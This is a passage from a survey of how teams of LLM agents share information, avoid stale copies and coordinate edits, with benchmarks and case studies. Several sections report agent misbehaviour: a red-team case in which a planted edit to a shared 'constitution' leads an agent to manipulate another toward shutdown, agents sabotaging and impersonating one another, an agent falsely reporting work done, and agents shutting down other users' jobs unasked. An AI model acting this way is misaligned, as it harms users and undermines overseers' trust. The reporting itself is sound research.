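and the reward for sharing a rating depends on how much it lowers Φ. If a rating raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, Φ falls by two bits. Repeating something that everyone knows earns nothing, and inventing a rating brings a penalty. An agent also earns a reward for asking a question if a truthful answer would lower Φ.

After this training, Qwen3-8B's score on HiddenBench rose from 64.2% to 75.0%, and its agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. Babu and colleagues, whose agents took turns, report only 14.9% for the untrained model on the same 65 tasks. How a study runs the discussion clearly affects the score, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. In three sets of conversations, Chen and colleagues also found that the trained agents ignored their teammates less often (in 22.8% of conversations,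 down from 26.3%) but withheld information about as often as before.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and rewarded only the quality of the final decision. On contract problems, the coordinator learned to question every participant, up from 80.6% of cases before training. The average score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. On merger agreements, which were not part of the training, the coordinator still questioned everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

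## Keeping copies of shared documents up to date

Agents can also pool facts by writing them to a shared store. In the shop, agent A would enter the server's Friday cut-off, agent B would enter the phones that update on Monday, and the lead would see both. This works only if the lead checks the store at the right time and the entries are still true.

### From blackboards to LLM agents

Researchers built systems around a shared store long before LLM agents existed. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program of the 1970s, had a blackboard, a common data structure that held the partial solution. Specialist programs monitored the blackboard and added contributions, such as a guess at a word, and a control program chose which of them would run next. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) describes the design and its history.

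Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) tried the idea with LLM agents in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*. Their agents had to answer data-analysis questions from large collections of files, including one with 1,556 files. Each helper agent first studied a group of related files. The main agent then posted requests on the blackboard, such as a request for a table of patients' ages, and each helper decided whether it could help. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this system scored 28.5% on average, compared with 24.0% when the main agent assigned requests to helpers by name. The other three models also scored higher with the blackboard.

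The likely reason is that the main agent did not have to know which helper had which files. The blackboard cost about 1.8 times as much per question but took no longer. Shared stores do not always help. In Silo-Bench, DeepSeek-V3.1 teams did worse with shared files than with messages.

### Why text in a context window goes stale

A file in a shared store has one current version. An agent's model sees only the text that a tool returned when the agent opened the file, and that text stays the same whatever happens to the file afterwards. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define the problem formally. Let oᵢ be what an agent saw when it read a source R at step i, and let Cⱼ be everything in its context at a later step j. The observation is stale if it is still in the context but a new reading would return something else:

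stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

An agent cannot check whether its copy of a file is still current without opening the file again, and nothing in its context window prompts it to do so. For example, an agent that maintains a shop's software reads in a file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold in the file to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no because it is using the old threshold.

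Agents may not check a shared store again unless their instructions tell them to. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes. Two of the agents each had half of the data for a joint calculation, so neither could finish without the number that the other wrote to the store. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra all looked in the store at the start. When the prompt included "check your workspace again before submitting", agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs. Without those words, they did so in 1 run of 50, because they did not look again after the other agent had written its number. A second, independently built version of the experiment gave the same two figures.

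The prompts never mentioned other agents, and an agent that knows it has teammates has more reason to check the shared store for changes. Still, a developer who relies on such a store should probably tell agents when to reread it.

### Resending everything or sending a notice

Software can avoid stale copies by giving every agent the current text each time it acts. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, do this with a blackboard. In each round, a controller picks some agents, and the software puts the whole board into each one's prompt, so the agents need no memory of their own. One agent deletes useless messages to keep the board short, and another looks for contradictions and asks the agents responsible to discuss them. The system averaged 81.7% on six sets of questions, compared with 80.1% for the better of its two models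 working alone with step-by-step reasoning.

Those boards held short discussions that ended after at most four rounds. Long documents and long jobs are another matter. With n agents, S steps and shared documents of |D| tokens in total, resending everything at every step costs

n × S × |D| tokens,

and most of these tokens repeat text that has not changed. The alternative is to send a short notice when a document changes and let each agent fetch the new version when it needs it. Processor designers faced the same choice in the 1980s.

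### The four MESI states

Each core in a modern processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches become outdated. Sending every new value to every core would overload the connections between them. Many processors therefore send a notice that invalidates the other copies, and a core fetches the new value only if it needs it.

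MESI, a widely used protocol of this kind, gives each copy one of four states:

- Modified: this core has changed its copy, and main memory is out of date. No other cache has a valid copy.
- Exclusive: this is the only cached copy, and it matches main memory. The core can change it without notifying the others.
- Shared: other caches may have copies too, and all of them match main memory. The core can read its copy but must invalidate the others before changing it.
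- Invalid: the copy is out of date, and the core must fetch the data again before using it.

### How Token Coherence applies them to artifacts

Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, uses the same four states for agents. Agents take the place of cores and artifacts take the place of data. A coordinating program keeps a table of each agent's copies and their states. In the shop, an edit to the specification would go like this:

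1. A, B and C have all read version 7, so their copies are shared.
2. A asks to edit. The coordinator makes A's copy exclusive and sends notices that make B's and C's copies invalid.
3. A edits its copy, which is now modified.
4. A saves. The coordinator stores the text as version 8, and A's copy becomes shared again.
5. B needs the specification, finds its copy invalid, and fetches version 8.
6. C is busy with other tests and fetches nothing yet. If A has saved version 9 by the time C needs the file, C never reads version 8.

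These steps are for eager invalidation. Parakhin recommends lazy invalidation, in which the coordinator sends the notices only when A saves, so B and C can keep using version 7 while A is editing.

The protocol has three rules:

- Single writer: two agents can never have modified copies of the same artifact at once.
- Version: an artifact's version number never goes down.
- Bounded staleness: no agent works from an out-of-date copy for more than K steps, where the developer chooses K.

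With K = 0, an agent has to check with the coordinator every time it uses an artifact. According to Parakhin, this removes the token savings.

Parakhin tested the rules for three agents and one artifact with a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events, and found no violations. This is weak evidence for the staleness rule. The rule's formula subtracts a version number from a count of steps, and the published operations don't enforce the limit, since an agent with a valid copy can keep reading it forever. The checked operations also send notices at the start of an edit, which is not the variant Parakhin recommends.

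If A stops responding during an edit, the coordinator takes back A's permission after 30 seconds by default and restores the last saved version. In Parakhin's own tests, a slow language-model service could cause a valid edit to time out and be lost.

### A worked example

Take 5 agents, 50 steps and one planning document of 8,192 tokens. Resending the document to every agent at every step costs

5 × 50 × 8,192 = 2,048,000 tokens.

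Now suppose the software sends notices instead. Agents change the document 5 times, and after each change the other four read it again. The agents need 5 first copies and 5 × 4 = 20 later ones. These 25 fetches cost

25 × 8,192 = 204,800 tokens,

a saving of 90%. Parakhin counts a notice as 12 tokens, so the 20 notices add only 240.

The paper also proves a guaranteed minimum saving. With n agents and W writes to an artifact, agents fetch it at most n(n + W) times, and dividing this by the n × S copies of the resending method gives

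saving ≥ 1 − (n + W)/S.

In this example, the lower bound on the saving is 1 − (5 + 5)/50, or 80%. The actual saving is larger because the bound allows for 50 fetches and the agents made only 25. The bound guarantees no saving once n + W reaches S, which can happen if agents write to the document at nearly every step.

The paper's introduction gives a different worst-case token count, which grows with (n + W) × |D|. In the example this is 10 × 8,192 = 81,920 tokens, enough for only 10 of the 25 fetches. The expression omits a factor of n that the proof includes.

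The comparison also depends on how wasteful the alternative is. Software that resent the document only when it changed would send the same 25 copies, 5 at the start and 4 after each write. Notices lead to fewer copies than this simpler method only when agents skip versions. If A made all five changes before anyone else looked again, the other four agents would fetch the document once each, for a total of 9 copies including the 5 at the start, or 73,728 tokens.

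### The simulated savings

Parakhin simulated 4 agents working for 40 steps with three documents of 4,096 tokens each. At each step, an agent acted with probability 0.75. When it acted, it chose a document at random and wrote to it with a set probability or otherwise read it. The table shows the average savings of lazy invalidation compared with resending all three documents to every agent at every step.

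| Probability that an action is a write | Guaranteed saving | Saving in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 80% | 92.3% |
| 25% | 65% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 84.2% |

Savings exceeded the guarantee because a document often changed several times before anyone needed it, so one fetch replaced several. With 16 agents and a 10% chance of writing, the saving was 84.1%. A simpler method, in which each copy expires after ten steps whether or not the document has changed, saved 70.2%. Parakhin also reports a saving of 80.6% when every action is a write, but agents in that simulation never open a document just to read it, which is unrealistic.

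These simulations did not run any language models. They measured token use, not whether agents with fresher copies complete more tasks. Parakhin names the lack of data from real systems as the main limitation. The savings also depend on the baseline. Parakhin found that every major framework examined resends documents in full by default, but agents in a Claude Code team open shared files only when they need them. Such a team already avoids most of the tokens used for resending, so it would save far fewer, but its agents get no warning when a file has changed.

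### The objection that agents reread everything anyway

If the specification is in agent B's context window, B's model processes it at every step, even if no one has changed it, so avoiding a second copy seems to save nothing.

Parakhin replies that modern agents no longer keep whole documents in their prompts. The prompt contains only a document's name, and the agent fetches the text through a tool when needed. Some systems fetch only the most relevant passages. Parakhin also points to the discounts that model providers give for repeated text. A system gets these discounts only if the start of its prompt stays the same from one call to the next, so the wide use of the discounts suggests that many systems do not paste in changed documents at every step.

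This reply addresses only how often a document enters the window, but the fetched text normally stays there and is processed again at each step. In the worked example, 5 agents that each keep one copy for 50 steps process 2,048,000 tokens of it in total, the same as with resending. The discount for repeated text lowers that bill, but it would also apply to an unchanged document that was resent in the same place in the prompt. The saving is therefore largest when the software removes a document after use, or when most agents need it only occasionally.

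One of Parakhin's results also counts against the reply. In a simulation of agents that hold only a document's name and fetch its text on demand, the recommended lazy variant used 341,036 tokens. The eager variant, which filled the agents' copies in advance, used 16,798, about a twentieth as many. Parakhin concludes that lazy notices suit documents embedded in the prompt, which is the case the objection is about, but also lists as a limitation that the method brings no benefit in that case.

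### Whether a notice is enough

Processor hardware checks a copy's state before a core can use it, so the core never computes with invalid data. But a language model processes everything in its context window, including text that a separate coordinator has marked invalid. Either the software has to remove the old text, or the agent has to act on a warning that the text is out of date.

Liu and colleagues tested both on 40 questions whose answers lay in a folder of documents. They changed a fact in a document, let the agent read it, and restored the original straight away, so that the agent's window held a false version of a file that was now correct. They then compared four treatments:

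- No notice: the software did nothing.
- Alert: it added a line saying that the file had been modified.
- Before and after: it gave the agent a tool that showed the change, and blocked any answer until the agent had used it.
- Repair: it corrected the old text in the agent's window.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 50.0% | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| Alert | 65.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
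| Before and after | 90.0% | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| Repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The alerts helped mainly when the agent reopened the file in response. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reopened the file, but in only 6 of the other 22. Showing the change worked better, but GLM 5.2 used about 663,000 tokens over the 40 questions with that tool, compared with 390,000 with repair. Repair also used fewer tokens than giving no notice at all.

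Concord, the system that makes the repairs, works in three steps:

1. When a tool returns text from a file, the software records which file and lines the text came from, and a hash of the file's contents as its version.
2. When the file changes, the software finds every agent whose copy overlaps the changed lines. An edit to the delivery-date field would not affect an agent that had read only the part about refunds.
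3. If the change is small, the software rewrites the old text in place. If it is large, the software hides the old text and tells the agent to read the file again.

Token Coherence, by comparison, treats each document as a single unit, so changing one word makes an agent fetch all of it.

The perfect score on 40 questions does not show that the method always works, because the questions involved only local files and changes that the prototype could detect. The prototype notices edits made with the agents' own editing tool, so it would miss a change that a person made in a text editor. It also does not correct conclusions that an agent has already drawn. If B has read the old date format and written "the server sends day, month, year" in its plan, Concord will update the copy of the specification but not the plan. Outdated conclusions like this can do harm, as outdated notes did in Hu and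 Ramachandran's tests.

### Wrong and planted entries

A current copy can still be wrong. Suppose agent C falsely writes in the shared store that the refunds page does not use the delivery date. Every agent that looks up the refunds page will read this, and a good invalidation protocol will keep all their copies current, including the error. If C had sent the claim in a direct message, only the recipient would have received it. An article published by O'Reilly, which also promotes the database MongoDB, describes how one agent's bad output enters the next agent's context as fact and shapes what that agent passes on.

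Some designs limit this spread. Salemi and colleagues had their helpers reply on a separate board that only the main agent could read, so the helpers could not influence one another. In *PatchBoard* (2026), software checks every write against a schema before it reaches the store. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, the system solved more tasks than a plain blackboard or one in JSON. Without the schema and the fixed form for edits, it used more than twice as many tokens per solved task. A schema check stops malformed entries, but it would accept C's sentence about the refunds page.

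Someone can also plant a false entry. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. One researcher persuaded Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server that Ash managed. The text was in an online document that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file.

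The researcher later added "holidays" to the document, each with its own rules of behaviour. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Without being asked, Ash shared the link to the document with another agent, which could then have picked up the same instructions.

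The case shows a danger in always reading the latest version. Ash agreed to one text and then obeyed a different one at the same address. If Ash had saved a hash of the text it agreed to, as agents using Agora do with their protocol documents, the software could have detected the edit. A single case does not show how often such attacks succeed, and others in the same exercise failed, including one that hid instructions in a fake system broadcast.

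### Records of who wrote what

An agent needs to know who wrote an entry to judge it. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, entries were not labeled with their author, so an agent could not tell its own notes from another's. In one run, two agents saved different numbers under the same name. The first agent later read back the second one's number and submitted its own instead, but it could work out that the second number was wrong only because its task was simple enough to check.

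A provenance record states who wrote an entry, when, and from which earlier entries. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, list four ways in which a shared store can fail:

- Agents read entries that they have no right to see.
- Agents go on using old entries after an update.
- Contradictory entries remain side by side.
- Nobody can trace an entry to its source.

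Their remedy is to store each entry with its writer, its content, who may read it, its place in time, and its provenance. C's claim might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "entry-52",
  "writer": "agent-c",
  "content": "The refunds page does not use the delivery date",
  "visible_to": "shop-team",
  "written_at": "2026-12-04T10:15:00Z",
  "derived_from": "entry-41",
  "supersedes": null
}
```

An agent that doubts the claim can open entry 41 and see what C relied on. To test this kind of tracing, Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four entries to MemClaw, a commercial memory service. Each chain ran from an observation through a hypothesis and a fix to a check of the fix. Following each chain back from its last entry, they found every entry in all 50, with the right writer recorded. Some of the researchers work for Caura.ai, the company behind the service, and the study did not compare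 it with any other. But they also report faults. For example, an agent could fetch another group's entries if it had their identifiers, which the company fixed the next day.

Handling contradictions proved harder. In all 90 cases where the service accepted two contradictory entries, it marked the older one as outdated. But it had rejected 206 of the 400 entries in the test as duplicates before checking them for contradictions. Some were duplicates, but others may have been corrections that the filter wrongly rejected, because a correction often differs only slightly from the original. For example, a program that compares texts for similarity would rate "The server returns day, month, year" and "The server returns year, month, day" as nearly identical. Preferring the newer entry is also risky, because a planted entry is often the newest.

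Provenance also helps after someone finds a mistake. If entry 41 turns out to be wrong, software can follow the links forward and flag every entry that depends on it, which Concord cannot do for an agent's plans. *MAP-Graph* (2026) records which entries derive from which, scores each entry according to its ancestry, and checks again when an agent is about to act on one. PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium, is a general format for such records.

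These methods depend on complete links. Margalit and colleagues' test program filled in every `derived_from` field, but an agent in real use would have to name its own sources. If C took its claim from an old summary and left the field empty, withdrawing the summary would leave the claim in the store.

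## Preventing agents from doing conflicting work

Agents with accurate, current information can still duplicate or contradict one another's work. All three agents in the shop might read the latest specification, and then two of them might write the same function or make different decisions about something the specification leaves open.

### Three kinds of conflict

Suppose the specification does not yet give a format for delivery dates, and agents A and B both start work.

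- **Duplicated work:** A and B each write a function that converts the old dates. Both functions work, and the shop has paid for two.
- **Colliding edits:** A and B change the same lines of the same file. In an ordinary shared file, the later save wipes out the earlier one. Git, the program most developers use to keep versions of their code, stops and reports a merge conflict.
- **Contradictory edits:** A makes the server send 2026-04-03, and B writes a client that expects 03/04/2026. They edited different files, so Git combines their work without a warning, and the app fails on the customer's phone.

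Contradictory edits are the hardest conflicts to catch because they go unreported unless someone has written a test for that case. The table shows which conflicts each common remedy prevents.

| Remedy | Duplicated work | Colliding edits | Contradictory edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a task | Yes, if tasks don't overlap | Only if each task has its own files | No |
| Locking a file | No | Yes | No |
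| Database transactions | Yes, for claims | Yes, for text in the database | Only for decisions recorded there |
| Separate branches, then merging | No | Found at the merge | Only if a test or compiler fails |
| One writer | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Splitting work by dependency | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, if the shared decision comes first |

### Claiming a task

An agent claims a task by putting its name against it on a shared list before starting. Checking the list and writing the name must be a single step. If A and C both read that task 12 is free and then both write their names, both will do the task. A database can combine the two:

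```sql
UPDATE tasks
SET owner = 'agent-c'
WHERE id = 12 AND owner IS NULL;
```

If A sends the same command with its own name at the same moment, the database runs one of the two first. The second changes nothing because the task already has an owner, so the agent that sent it has to pick another task.

Developers can make an agent's claim on a task expire in case the agent crashes, but a slow agent may then lose its task, much as it could lose an edit in Token Coherence.

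Agents that run on the same model probably need claims more than people do, because the agents tend to make the same choices. In an early version of an experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a Git branch named "mvp-game-loop". Claims don't help if the tasks overlap. If one agent claims "show the delivery date" and another claims "fix the order page", both will write the date function.

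### Locks and transactions

A lock lets only one agent at a time change a file. Agent A locks the specification, reads it, edits it, saves it and releases the lock, while agent C waits. C then starts from A's version, so neither edit is lost.

Waiting for locks can slow a team considerably, because an agent may hold a lock for minutes while its model reasons. If every agent needs the same lock for 40% of its working time, the team can do at most the work of 1/0.4 = 2.5 agents that never wait, however many agents it has. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a third-party summary of experiments at the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that locks cut the throughput of 20 agents to that of two or three. Some agents also did not release their locks or failed while holding them.

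A transaction is a group of database operations that takes effect completely or not at all, and that other agents' operations can't interfere with while it runs. For example, when agent C finishes a task, one transaction can mark the task done, record where the result is, and make the next task available. If C crashes partway through, the database undoes any changes the transaction has made.

Transactions also let an agent avoid holding a lock while the model thinks. C reads version 7 of the specification, writes its text, and then asks the database to save that text as version 8 only if the current version is still 7. If A has already saved a new version, the database rejects C's text, and C has to read A's version and try again. Programmers call this optimistic concurrency control. According to the same summary, it was less fragile than locks but did not solve Cursor's problem. Without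 a lead, agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits, and no agent took charge of the whole job.

A database can prevent some contradictions. Suppose it has a table of decisions in which each name may appear only once. If agent A records `delivery_date_format` as year-month-day and agent B then tries to record day/month/year under the same name, the database rejects B's entry, and B can look up A's choice. This works only if both agents notice that they are making a decision and use the same name for it.

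### Separate branches and merging

In Git, each agent can work on its own branch, a separate line of versions that starts from a common copy. When an agent finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the main branch. Git compares the agent's branch and the main branch with the common copy. If the changes are in different places, Git combines them, and if they overlap, it reports a conflict. Agents don't have to wait for each other while they work, but someone has to resolve any conflicts later.

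Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor's agents handled conflicts badly, usually overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own. Cursor therefore assigned each conflict to an agent that had written neither change. It also replaced Git with its own version-control system, because Git's locks could not handle hundreds of agents, and let agents flag files that had grown too large so that another agent could split them up.

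Lin compared Cursor's old and new systems on the same task, writing the database program SQLite from scratch using only its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and Cursor paused it. In that run, 1,173 agents had edited the most contested file, and the system had duplicated work by creating three separate packages for handling database queries. The new system had fewer than 1,000 merge conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests by then.

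Cursor changed many things at once, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most. The comparison is also about the company's own product, but the difference in conflicts is too large to be chance.

### One writer, or work in the right order

Cognition's advice to let one agent do all the writing avoids most conflicts, but that agent has to do everything in sequence.

A compromise is to have one writer for each decision. In Cursor's system, planning agents make the design decisions themselves and must not let two branches of the work settle the same question. They record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference that the compiler checks. If two planners still contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references carry the result to the dependent code.

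Developers can also split the work by dependency, so that a task is ready when everything it depends on is done. In the shop, somebody settles the date format first, and then A, B and C work at the same time. This order limits how much extra agents can help. Suppose the specification takes 10 minutes, the server and client 60 each, and the tests 40. One agent needs 170 minutes. Three agents need 70, because the other tasks can't start until the specification is ready, and a hundred agents would also need 70.

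### Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026

Anthropic's largest published examples of coordinated agents come from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. Mathematicians had since been trying to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and expected this to take years.

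In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete proof in Lean that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University.

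The effort succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform designed at Columbia. The paper *Prove2Me* (2026) describes it as a way for many people's agents to work on one proof. Its central part is a dependency graph, a map of which statements rest on which others:

1. Each statement has a card in the graph, with Fermat's theorem at the top.
2. An agent that can't prove a statement directly splits it into smaller ones, each with its own card.
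3. Other agents usually check that the new statements are true.
4. Any agent can ask the graph which unproved statements are ready, and work on one.
5. Lean checks each proof, taking the smaller statements it relies on as given. When the last of these has a proof, the platform marks the larger statement as proved too.

The graph kept the project's state outside the agents' context windows. Agents could search it by plain-language descriptions and reuse a theorem instead of proving it again. Statements and proofs were in separate files, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same files.

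The third step matters because an agent might spend days trying to prove a false statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a lemma that one agent approved on the last day after only arguing about a particular case. Another agent worked out that case and found a counterexample before anybody had started on a proof.

People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, but the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally set priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. The platform had checked cards only one at a time. Afterwards, Anthropic rechecked everything, working outside the platform, and made sure that no chain of theorems led back to itself.

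### A thousand agents in November 2026

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the task without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the run, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers used an early version of that model.

The agents received a list of 60 statements to prove: the final theorem and 59 milestones leading to it. They also got a one-sentence sketch of the usual route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier run. The prompt told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The agents decided how to organise the rest. The software around them sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

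Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual machine with no internet access. Anthropic had first tried a single shared machine, but more than half of the runs with 100 agents stopped or had to restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. With separate machines the agents had no files in common, so Anthropic gave them two shared places to put things:

- A Postgres database held the lead's instructions, the tasks and the notes. Agents used it to claim tasks, tell others what they had found and log finished work.
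- A Git repository held the proofs and plans. Each agent had its own branch and opened merge requests to add its work to the main one, where a grader checked it.

Martin says the database was chosen because it offers general ways to organise information, its transactions can handle a thousand agents writing at once, and Claude already knows how to use it. All the agents' requests passed through a gateway outside the sandboxes. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

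The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the September run. It used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as that run, and its proof was a seventh as long.

These figures don't show that a general database is better than a purpose-built graph, because the November team also had a newer model, many more agents, and the results of the first run to start from. The list of milestones split the theorem into 60 parts in advance, which replaced some of the work agents had previously done with the graph. Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, also points out that the run produced no new proof of the theorem, only a version that a computer can check. Still, ordinary tools were enough for a thousand agents to work together for more than a day, which much smaller groups could not do in the early attempts.

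### Why machine-checked proofs suit this method

A theorem's statement in Lean is an exact interface. An agent that uses the theorem needs to know only the statement, so a clumsy proof doesn't affect anything else. In the shop, by contrast, the client may depend on any of dozens of small choices in the server's code, such as what to send when there is no date.

Lean also catches most contradictions. If A and B define the same concept differently, Lean won't accept a proof about A's version as a proof about B's. By contrast, a program can compile and pass its tests with the dates the wrong way round. Since Lean checks every proof, the lead also doesn't have to trust a helper's report that a task is done.

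Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so a wrong definition could yield a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For the final theorem in September, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.

Some software comes close to these conditions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000. The compiler can build Linux on three types of processor, a demanding test that a computer can run. Most software has no test that thorough.

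### CooperBench: when edits depend on each other

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two agents coordinate on ordinary code, using 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program. The agents could message each other at any time but could not see each other's files. The two features were always compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions changed overlapping code. At the end, software merged the agents' changes, with a small model resolving trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation, and ran the tests for both features.

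Teams of agents running the 2025 models GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks. A single agent that built both of a task's features succeeded about twice as often. Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 of the tasks, and success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were clearly easier than average, so only the decline is informative.

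Letting agents message each other significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly change success rates. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Those that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for those that did not. Conflicts were also less common when messages named particular files and line numbers.

This is because the agents used messages to agree on where each would edit but neglected what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues call these spatial and semantic coordination. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Their changes merged cleanly, but the combined code failed, as the shop's code would if it used two date formats.

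Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not see that agent's copy of the code, so it had no way to find out. The communication itself was at fault in only the remaining 26%, for example because an agent never answered a question.

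### Newer models building a game

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments show how this has changed with newer models. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy web game. Each agent had its own machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic measured what fraction of their pull requests the agents merged and how much they worked on the same files.

For the second measure, let p be the share of a file that a given agent wrote. The agent's code-sharing score is the average of 1 − p over its files, weighted by p:

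score = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p.

An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores (0 + 0.2 × 0.8)/1.2, or about 0.13. An agent that works only on its own files scores 0.

Groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 shared files but merged few of their changes. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and abandoned many of them after they conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 groups both shared files and merged most of their work.

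Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and confusing interfaces. Agents can therefore merge their work well and still make a bad product, and the experiment doesn't show whether the Sonnet 5 groups' closer cooperation improved their games.

### Agents with contradictory instructions

Claims and locks cannot resolve a conflict that is in the instructions themselves. In another of Anthropic's August experiments, three agents running the same model each had four hours to rewrite the same Python server program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each agent had its own machine and access to the one that ran the server, but did not know about the other agents.

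The agents soon took one another's changes for deliberate interference and fought back. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. An agent with full control of the machine can remove any lock, so locks work only among agents that respect them or cannot override them.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to decide. Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest for the fastest version, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. In one contest, the Rust agent proposed criteria that looked neutral but were likely to favour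 Rust.

### MAMUBench: one agent for each user

More often, users want different things but a compromise exists. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served one user and shared a limited resource. Researchers' agents shared a token budget for overnight jobs, patients' agents shared the calendar of a fully booked clinic, personal assistants shared a group food order or a travel booking, and programmers' agents shared the machines that test code before a release. Paliskara and colleagues released the first three settings in November 2026 as a benchmark, MAMUBench.

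For comparison, a single coordinator agent served all the users at once. The table's scores for the token budget and the code release are percentages of the best achievable result. Its scores for the clinic are the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also finding a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
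|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

All the teams in the table could exchange messages. Without them, teams managed only 7% and 2% on the token budget.

The agents failed differently in each setting. With the token budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running the GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator when they had a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to put the most valuable jobs first.

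In the clinic, the Opus 5 team usually had the information it needed even when it missed a deadline. Among the missed deadlines where facts about the patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. The agents tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what relatives reported and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team to 95.3%, above its coordinator.

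In group orders, the problem was timing. In each scenario, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, that the others had to take into account. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but in only 47% to 67% was the request in its context window by the time it ordered. Messages reached the model only at its next user turn, so an agent could fill the cart and pay while the message was still waiting. Orders met the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in the window, and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not.

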